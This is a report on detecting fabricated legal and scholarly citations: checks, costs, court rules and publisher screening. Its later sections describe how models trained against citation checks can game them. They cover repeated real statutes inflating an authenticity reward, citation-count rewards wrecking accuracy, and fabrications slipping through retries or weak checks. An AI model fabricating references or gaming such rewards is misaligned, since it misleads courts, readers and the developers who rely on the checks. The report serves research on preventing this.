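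The problem is better documented for Google Scholar. When a reference matches nothing in its index, Google Scholar may create a record from the reference alone and label it "CITATION". Tay, a librarian in Singapore, describes one such record in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. The paper in that record doesn't exist but had collected 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the reference may have begun as a human error. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it.

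Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, describe a similar record, a Google Scholar entry for a paper supposedly presented at a 2024 conference, although the listed authors had published no such paper. Zhao and colleagues found that references with a Google Scholar entry but no real publication had become much more common since 2024 in all four collections they studied.

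Their own method could have let some of these through. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar gave a clear match or showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. An invented title that enough authors had copied would have met the second condition. Copying on that scale does happen. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real machine learning paper in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations for that version.

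Checking a reference against a journal's numbering can sometimes reveal a problem that a lookup in a contaminated database would miss. Xu and colleagues found a security paper that cites volume 54, page 862 of an engineering education journal. The reference has a Google Scholar record, so a lookup there would succeed, and a group of researchers regularly cites it, but the volume and page don't fit the journal's records for that year. Xu and colleagues suggest that the authors may have been citing an internal or restricted paper.

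A checker should not accept a Google Scholar record that has no document behind it. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create such records, according to Tay. But if their matching is too loose, they can still link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. Nobody appears to have measured how often invented references pass a lookup because of records without documents or loose matching.

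### What each check costs

A program can test thousands of references against a numbering table in about a second. Looking up 1,000 references takes about 17 minutes at CourtListener's rate limit. For scholarly references, *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) reports results from three databases within seconds. LawDroid's tool took 50 seconds to check the *Mata* filing, just over a minute for Ambrogi's brief as a Word file, and about three minutes when he uploaded a PDF.

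Checking whether a case supports a claim takes longer. Mellea-LRC is a free tool that two master's students at Georgia Tech built with IBM software. It extracts the case citations from a document, checks whether each case exists, and tests whether it supports the text. This takes about eight minutes per document, according to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). The students tested it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, but the announcement doesn't report what share of them the tool caught or how often it raised false alarms. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 took about 17 steps for each short excerpt.

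Human review is slower still. In the example with 66 fabrications, a reviewer would receive 29 references from the structural check, 123 from the lookup and 15 from the name comparison, or 167 in all. Checking whether these exist would take 14 hours at an assumed five minutes each, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000 references. Someone would still have to read the other 833 sources to see whether they support the claims they are cited for.

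The software is cheap by comparison. When LawNext tested it, LawDroid's tool cost $25 a month for up to 100 reports, after five free ones. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* lists two free checkers and another that starts at $19.99 a document.

Some search tools avoid much of this work by not letting the model write references. Tay describes a design in which each retrieved passage has an identifier and the model cites only the identifier. Ordinary code then confirms that the identifier belongs to a retrieved document and inserts the full reference from the database. Tay checked 100 references from academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent a source, though they can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

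### Who runs the checks in 2026

American courts have mostly made filers responsible for checking their references. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court, with or without a lawyer, has vouched that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI, and it prescribes no method of checking. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. In an accompanying order, the Supreme Court of Florida barred lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure and certification rules, which had varied from court to court (*In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, 2026).

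Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that, from the start of 2027, the federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation. A clean result from an automated checker would not be enough. Connecticut's judges also require independent verification, but only of material that AI tools produced, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

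Opposing lawyers may also have a duty to check citations. Black reports that in *Landberg v. City of New York*, an appellate judge criticised a lawyer for failing to tell the court about the other side's fake citations. Law firms can choose from a growing range of citation-checking products. BriefCatch RealityCheck, for example, first looks up citations in a database, then uses AI to check for misquotations and misdescribed holdings.

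Courts' own decisions also contain citation errors. Courtready, a Canadian legal research company, indexed nearly 2,500 Federal Court decisions from January 2025 to August 2026 and compared the name of each cited case with its neutral citation. Staff then read the citing decision and the decision that the number led to. They confirmed 38 errors in 38 decisions, or about 1.5% of the total (Mach, 2026, *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*). A structural check would probably have missed most of these, because so few neutral citation numbers are unassigned. Tom Macintosh Zheng, the company's co-founder, reported the errors partly because he feared that people would wrongly blame them on AI.

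Journal publishers check references when authors submit a paper. *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair* (Hansen, 2026), a company announcement from September, reports that ScholarOne, which journals use to manage submissions, is adding an automated checker called Veracity. The checker shows editors retracted sources, mismatched details and references that may not exist. The announcement gives no error rates.

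*The Lancet* also screens new submissions for references that it can't find in databases, and its editors investigate doubtful ones later. Sabine Kleinert, the journal's deputy editor, told 林 (2026), *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that existing tools can't reliably detect highly realistic fabrications. Editors who find invented references will reject the paper even after the acceptance process has begun.

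Conferences have adopted similar penalties. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers with invented references without sending them for full review. The ACL, a society for research on language processing, did the same during review for its 2026 conference, but in its final checks it still found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent works. EMNLP, another language conference, has started working with the commercial checker GPTZero. When GPTZero scanned 300 ICLR submissions, it flagged 90, and human reviewers confirmed an invented reference in 50 of them. Automatically rejecting every flagged paper would have excluded 40 that had no confirmed invented reference.

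Tay reports that arXiv now bans authors for one year if they submit obviously unchecked AI material, such as invented references. This penalty makes human confirmation more important, but human checking has limits too. Topaz began his audit after a chatbot added an invented reference to one of his own articles. He knew the risk and had checked every reference, but he didn't notice the invented one until a journal editor questioned it.

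### Why check structure first

In the worked example, the structural check removed only 29 of 1,000 references from the queue, which would save about half a minute of lookups. Any citation with an impossible page number would have failed the lookup anyway. The reasons for running the structural check first therefore go beyond speed.

A failed structural check is easier to interpret than a failed lookup. A missing record may reflect a gap in the database, but a page number beyond the end of a volume is wrong regardless of what the database contains. Structural checks also cover references that CourtListener's service doesn't look up, such as verses and statute sections. A lawyer can run them on an office computer without sending a confidential draft to another company. For online checkers, Black advises firms to ask where the data is stored and who can see it.

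Structural checks are easy enough to run on every reference, which matters because fabrications are usually scattered. Zhao and colleagues found that the rise in untraceable references came mainly from papers in which they made up no more than a tenth of the list. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, a reviewer who checks five at random has only a one in eight chance of finding it.

The main objection is that people may trust a reference just because it passed. LawDroid's tool shows valid citations in green, and the company's chief executive, Tom Martin, said that lawyers using it "now have no excuses for citing hallucinated cases". Ambrogi agreed that lawyers should use such a tool, but as a final safeguard after reading every source. A green mark would be even more misleading after a structural check alone, since 46 of the 971 references that passed in the example were fabricated.

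No study appears to have measured whether such labels make people read less. A checker can reduce the risk by stating exactly what it tested, as in "page is within the volume; case not looked up", and by giving no general mark of approval until it has found the source and matched the name. Under Florida's rule, someone who relied on a structural pass when signing a filing would be vouching that the cases exist, which the check did not test.

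## Using the checks to train models, and how models could come to pass them

Developers can also use these checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Structural checks are appealing for scoring because they take almost no computation. But a fabricated reference that passes gets the same score as a correct one, so training can make both more common.

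### When guessing pays

Suppose a reference that passes the check earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a reference that fails costs *L* points. A model that doesn't know the right reference can abstain or guess. If *q* is the chance that a guess passes, guessing earns an average of

*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*

which is better than abstaining when

*L* < *q* / (1 − *q*)

For an ISBN, *q* is 1/10 and the threshold is about 0.11, so even a small penalty makes guessing lose points on average. For a verse guessed between 1 and 30 in an average Bible chapter, *q* is 26/30 and the threshold is 6.5. With a penalty of 1, an invented verse would still earn 0.73 points on average. For US patent numbers from 2012, *q* is 0.994 and the threshold is about 167. A penalty that large is useless in practice, because one false alarm would cancel the reward for 167 correct references.

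Kalai and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why models keep guessing after training. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so *L* is 0 and abstaining is never the best choice. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure, so developers who tune their models to these benchmarks will favour the one that guesses. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because a wrong guess still isn't penalised when the search fails.

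One proposal is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the target is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%. Answering then raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above *t*.

This works if the grader catches every wrong answer. A structural check lets a share *q* of them through, which lowers the confidence at which citing pays. If the model's reference has a probability *p* of being right, and every correct reference passes, citing pays when

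*p* > (*t* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

| Check | Confidence needed, penalty of 1 | Confidence needed, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect check | 50% | 90% |
| ISBN check digit | 44% | 89% |
| Verse range | None | 25% |
| Existence of a US patent number | None | None |

The check digit comes close to a perfect check, but no penalty discourages a model that calculates the digit, because *q* is then 1.

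### Retrying until a reference passes

Fabrications can get through without any change to the model if a program rejects failed references and asks for new ones. The chance that at least one of *k* independent guesses passes is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

An invented ISBN has a 10% chance of passing, and ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one that passes. A case citation is harder to guess if the checker tests both the first page and the court. A random page labelled "11th Cir." in volume 924 of the Federal Reporter passes only 0.7% of the time, though a hundred guesses would still have a 48% chance of producing at least one that passes.

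Allowing retries also makes a pass weaker evidence that a reference is real. Suppose a model cites 100 books, gives the right ISBN for 90 of them at the first attempt, and invents the other ten. About one invented number passes, so roughly 1% of the references that pass are fabricated. If the program allows ten attempts for each book, only invented numbers are retried, six or seven of the ten eventually pass, and the fabricated share rises to nearly 7%.

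The evidence for this effect comes from mathematics. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) examines problems that a model fails repeatedly before one of its answers satisfies an imperfect checker. The more attempts a model needed, the more likely the accepted answer was to be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that if a wrong answer passes with probability *f*, the success rate over *N* attempts is at most *N* × *f* lower than it would be with a checker that never accepts wrong answers. With an *f* of 0.001, three attempts lower the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. For an ISBN check *f* is 0.1, so after ten attempts *N* × *f* reaches 1 and no longer rules out any drop in the success rate.

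*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) mentions an existing retry loop for citations, Citation-Enhanced Generation, which rewrites unsupported claims until citations back every sentence. Comparing a claim with its source is a much stronger test than checking that a number is in range, but some false matches will still pass, and more will get through with repeated attempts. Nobody appears to have measured how much retrying raises the share of fabricated references among those that pass.

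None of this requires the model to aim at passing. The program throws away the failures, and whatever remains has passed by construction.

### Learning the rules from training

A model can also learn numbering rules from ordinary training text, as ChatGPT apparently had when it matched year to volume in the invented *Mata* cases. Rewarding a model for passing the checks would reinforce this learning, because an invented reference that follows the rules would score higher than one that breaks them.

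Training can also teach a model to cite more often, even when it has nothing to cite. Naboulsi tested this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), using twelve versions of openly available models taken from successive stages of training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. The models answered 900 questions about case law, science and medicine under four sets of instructions, and Naboulsi recorded the predictions before collecting answers.

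The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation. Base models have had only the first stage of training.

| | Plain question | Request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models after further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised the second row only to about 45%, so length explains less than half of the increase. The figures for base models are low partly because these models rarely cite anything. A fourth base model, added later, behaved differently. Its rate rose from 48% to 72% when Naboulsi asked for citations.

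These results fit reward hacking but don't establish it. Most of the increase appeared after supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most for real but obscure sources, and it did not. Models that had only learned to follow instructions might produce the same pattern, since they would write two citations when asked for two. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". Settling it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

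In a further test, Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, with no information about whether the sources existed. The program scored the further-trained model's answer higher in 86% of pairs, and in 79% of pairs where the two answers differed by no more than one citation. Using a scorer like this to train models would be risky because it would reward more citations, including false ones.

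*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) suggests another way a citing habit could form. When answering research-level mathematics questions, models released in 2026 by DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen cited far more than their 2025 predecessors and gave more fake references per answer, though the share of their citations that were fake did not always rise. The researchers conjecture that developers had trained the newer models with search tools and rewarded them for citing what they found. The models had no internet access in the test, so they may have kept citing and invented what they would normally have looked up. The researchers could not observe the training, but a developer could test the conjecture by training two copies of a model, one with search and one without.

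### Choosing a reference because it will pass

To deliberately choose a false reference that passes a check, a model would have to represent the check in some way and pick the reference because the check would accept it. A false patent number that passes is not evidence of this, because almost any patent number passes.

No study of fabricated references appears to have shown deliberate selection. Naboulsi measured behaviour and explicitly makes no claim about deception, but also trained a classifier on the internal activations of one small model. It ranked a random fabricated citation as more suspicious than a random real one 89% of the time. The activations therefore contain information related to fabrication, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to decide what to cite, or that the model "knows" a citation is false in any ordinary sense. A classifier trained on general true and false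 statements did no better than chance on the same citations.

The possibility that models deliberately choose fabrications that will pass a check is still worth testing, because models trained on tasks with exploitable scoring have sometimes reasoned explicitly about how a grader would score them. A researcher could ask a model the same questions while naming different checks, and see whether it shifts towards fabrications that the named check can't catch. But such a shift might come from a learned habit of following cues in the prompt. It would be stronger evidence if the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no source and was picking a number that would pass.

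### Why fewer flags can mislead

If a developer trains a model against a check, the check will probably flag fewer references. This can happen because the model fabricates less or because its fabrications pass the check more often.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 references, of which 66 are fabricated, and a check that wrongly flags 1% of correct references. Suppose training cuts the share of fabrications the check catches from 30% to 2% but leaves the number of fabrications unchanged. The fabricated share of the references that pass then rises from 4.7% to 6.5%, even though the number of flags falls from 29 to about 11, which looks like a large improvement.

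The same 11 flags would appear if the catch rate had stayed at 30% and the number of fabrications had fallen from 66 to about two. Someone has to check references that passed to tell the two cases apart. In a random sample of 200, a reviewer would expect to find about 13 fabrications if the catch rate had fallen, and most likely none if the number of fabrications had. Checking the sample at five minutes per reference would take about 17 hours. Detecting the smaller change from 4.7% to 6.5% would require roughly 2,500 references from before training and 2,500 from after it.

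### Rewards for real citations

Researchers have trained several models with rewards for citing real or relevant sources. The clearest case of gaming comes from Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on Chinese law, and one of their rewards was the share of statute citations that were authentic:

reward = authentic citations / all citations

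The program looked for the closest real provision and accepted a citation only if the statute's name and number matched and the quoted text appeared in the official version, which is far stricter than a structural check. The model still raised its score by citing the same real statutes repeatedly. An answer with one false citation and one real one earns a reward of 1/2. Citing the real one nine times raises the reward to 9/10, even though the false one is still there.

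| | Before this training | Reward kept on throughout | Reward withdrawn when progress stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for applying the right law | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

The reward rose by 72% while the legal score barely moved. Repetition may not explain all of the rise. Multiplying the averages suggests that false citations fell from about 1.5 to 0.8 per answer after training, but this estimate is rough because the averages are of ratios.

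The last column shows Hu and colleagues' remedy. They tested the model regularly on separate questions, withdrew the reward once it stopped improving the results, and returned to the best saved version. Counting each distinct statute once would be a simpler fix. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, penalises answers with more than 3.5 citations per source. A similar cap would probably have penalised the repeated statutes, which averaged nearly five mentions each.

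A cruder reward did more damage in *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), which trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. Citations per answer rose about tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.61, but accuracy fell from 50% to 7% because most answers reached the length limit before giving a yes or no.

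They then ran a structural check on 84 of the trained model's answers. It found 12 case names, all of which passed. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had learned to satisfy the check, because a bare case name passed if each party's name had at least three letters. Some of the names were probably real cases that the program had cut short, such as "Shoe v. Washington" for *International Shoe v. Washington*. Others looked wrong, such as *Bowers v. Hardy*, which resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The check also rejected any full citation with a volume number above 600. It would have failed every genuine case in volume 924 of the Federal Reporter, and a model rewarded for passing it would have learned to avoid recent volumes.

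Rewards tied to the correct source have worked better. Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, gave models a question and ten retrieved sections of law. A program scored each answer in stages:

1. Up to 1 point for the required format.
2. If the format was right, up to half a point for citing only sections that the model had been given.
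3. If the answer passed both tests, up to 1 point for how well the cited sections matched the correct ones.

The training included a separate reward for the quality of the answer. On questions similar to the training data, one model's citation F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.68. Training the same model to imitate good answers raised it only to 0.57. On harder tax questions, the first model improved from 0.13 to 0.21, but another fell from 0.21 to 0.16.

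Rewarding a model only for its citations can make its answers worse. Without a reward for answer quality, a third model improved its citation F1 from 0.43 to 0.67, but its answers covered slightly less of the correct answer than before training and contradicted it more often. When a reward for resembling the correct answer was added back, both measures of quality improved and citation F1 reached 0.70.

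A citation reward may also add little when other rewards already encourage the same behaviour. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a research assistant to write long answers with sources, using detailed marking criteria that a language model kept updating during training. They also rewarded citations that supported the claims they were attached to, but only for the first 650 steps of the main run. When they split a training run in two, with and without the citation reward, the results were similar. They also describe how a model can copy retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision. A content match would reward this because a copied sentence is always supported by its source, even if it doesn't help answer the question. Their system can add a criterion that penalises such copying when it appears.

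Another design prevents invented references instead of penalizing them. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper to cite at a given point in a scientific text. The model can search Semantic Scholar and inspect the results, but it must answer with a paper it has retrieved, so every answer exists. The reward depends only on whether the answer is the paper cited in the original text. The remaining errors are real papers cited in the wrong place, though some may be acceptable alternatives that the reward counts as wrong.

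### Teaching a model to abstain

Training against a check can also make a model more honest if the check is accurate and abstaining scores better than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model answers a question eight times, and some answers are wrong and the rest unsure, a scheme that gives 0 for both scores all eight the same, so the model learns nothing from them. Under TruthRL's scheme, the unsure answers score above the group's average, so training makes them more likely. Over training, the model abstained more often on one group of questions and less often on another, so it didn't simply learn to refuse.

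The same scheme would fail with a weak check. A penalty of 1 discourages invented ISBNs, but an invented verse or patent number would still get a higher reward than "I don't know". Training would then teach the model to cite when it should abstain, and the flag count would not reveal the problem.

Accuracy also means accepting correct references. CourtListener's lookup could not find about 10% of the citations in a set of older briefs. If a program scored those as failures with a penalty of 9, a citation that the model was certain of would earn on average

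0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0

which is no better than abstaining. The model would learn to avoid sources that the database covers poorly, such as unpublished cases, even when they were the right ones to cite. Scoring "not found" as 0 would prevent this when a gap in the database could explain the result, but it would also remove the penalty for some fabrications.

Instructions alone have a more limited effect. In Naboulsi's study, telling models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) found in *LegalCiteBench* that similar instructions reduced some confident fabrication but made the remaining citations no more accurate. They tested 21 models without search access, and the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at recalling or completing legal citations. An honest model would have to abstain on most of those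 questions, so it would also need a database to give useful citations.

### Safeguards

The reward should depend on a content match wherever the source text is available. A program that rewards every working identifier also rewards those that lead to the wrong source. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* describes a fabricated reference to a paper called "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL". Its arXiv number worked but led to a paper with a different title and authors. Comparing the titles would have exposed the fabrication. Sahoo and Shenk likewise recommend replacing the number of citations in their reward with the number that a case-law database confirms. Structural checks can still come first, as long as the model isn't rewarded for passing them.

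Developers should also keep some checks out of training and use them only for evaluation, and these checks must differ in substance from the reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, which their reward also encouraged. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, whether right or wrong. Similarly, a model trained on case lookups is better evaluated by checking pinpoint pages or quotations than first pages, since any citation that passes the lookup also passes a first-page test.

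A check can lose its independence even if it is never part of the reward. If a team trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it has selected for passing that check. Hu and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by using one set of questions to decide when to withdraw the reward and another to report results.

People should also audit random samples of passing references before and after training, because no automatic check can reveal its own misses. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that the reported share of unsupported citations depends on the verifier as well as the citations. It uses human labels to set the verifier's threshold so that the verifier catches at least a chosen share of unsupported citations, such as 95%. This guarantee applies to citations like those in the labelled sample,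 and training changes the citations a model produces, so people need to label a new sample after each round of training.

The audit should record how many attempts each reference took and sample the retried ones separately. In the example with 100 books, checking only the references that passed on a later attempt would find five or six of the six or seven fabrications that got through. A program can avoid most of the problem by allowing one retry for a malformed reference and, if that fails, leaving the citation blank for a person to fill in.
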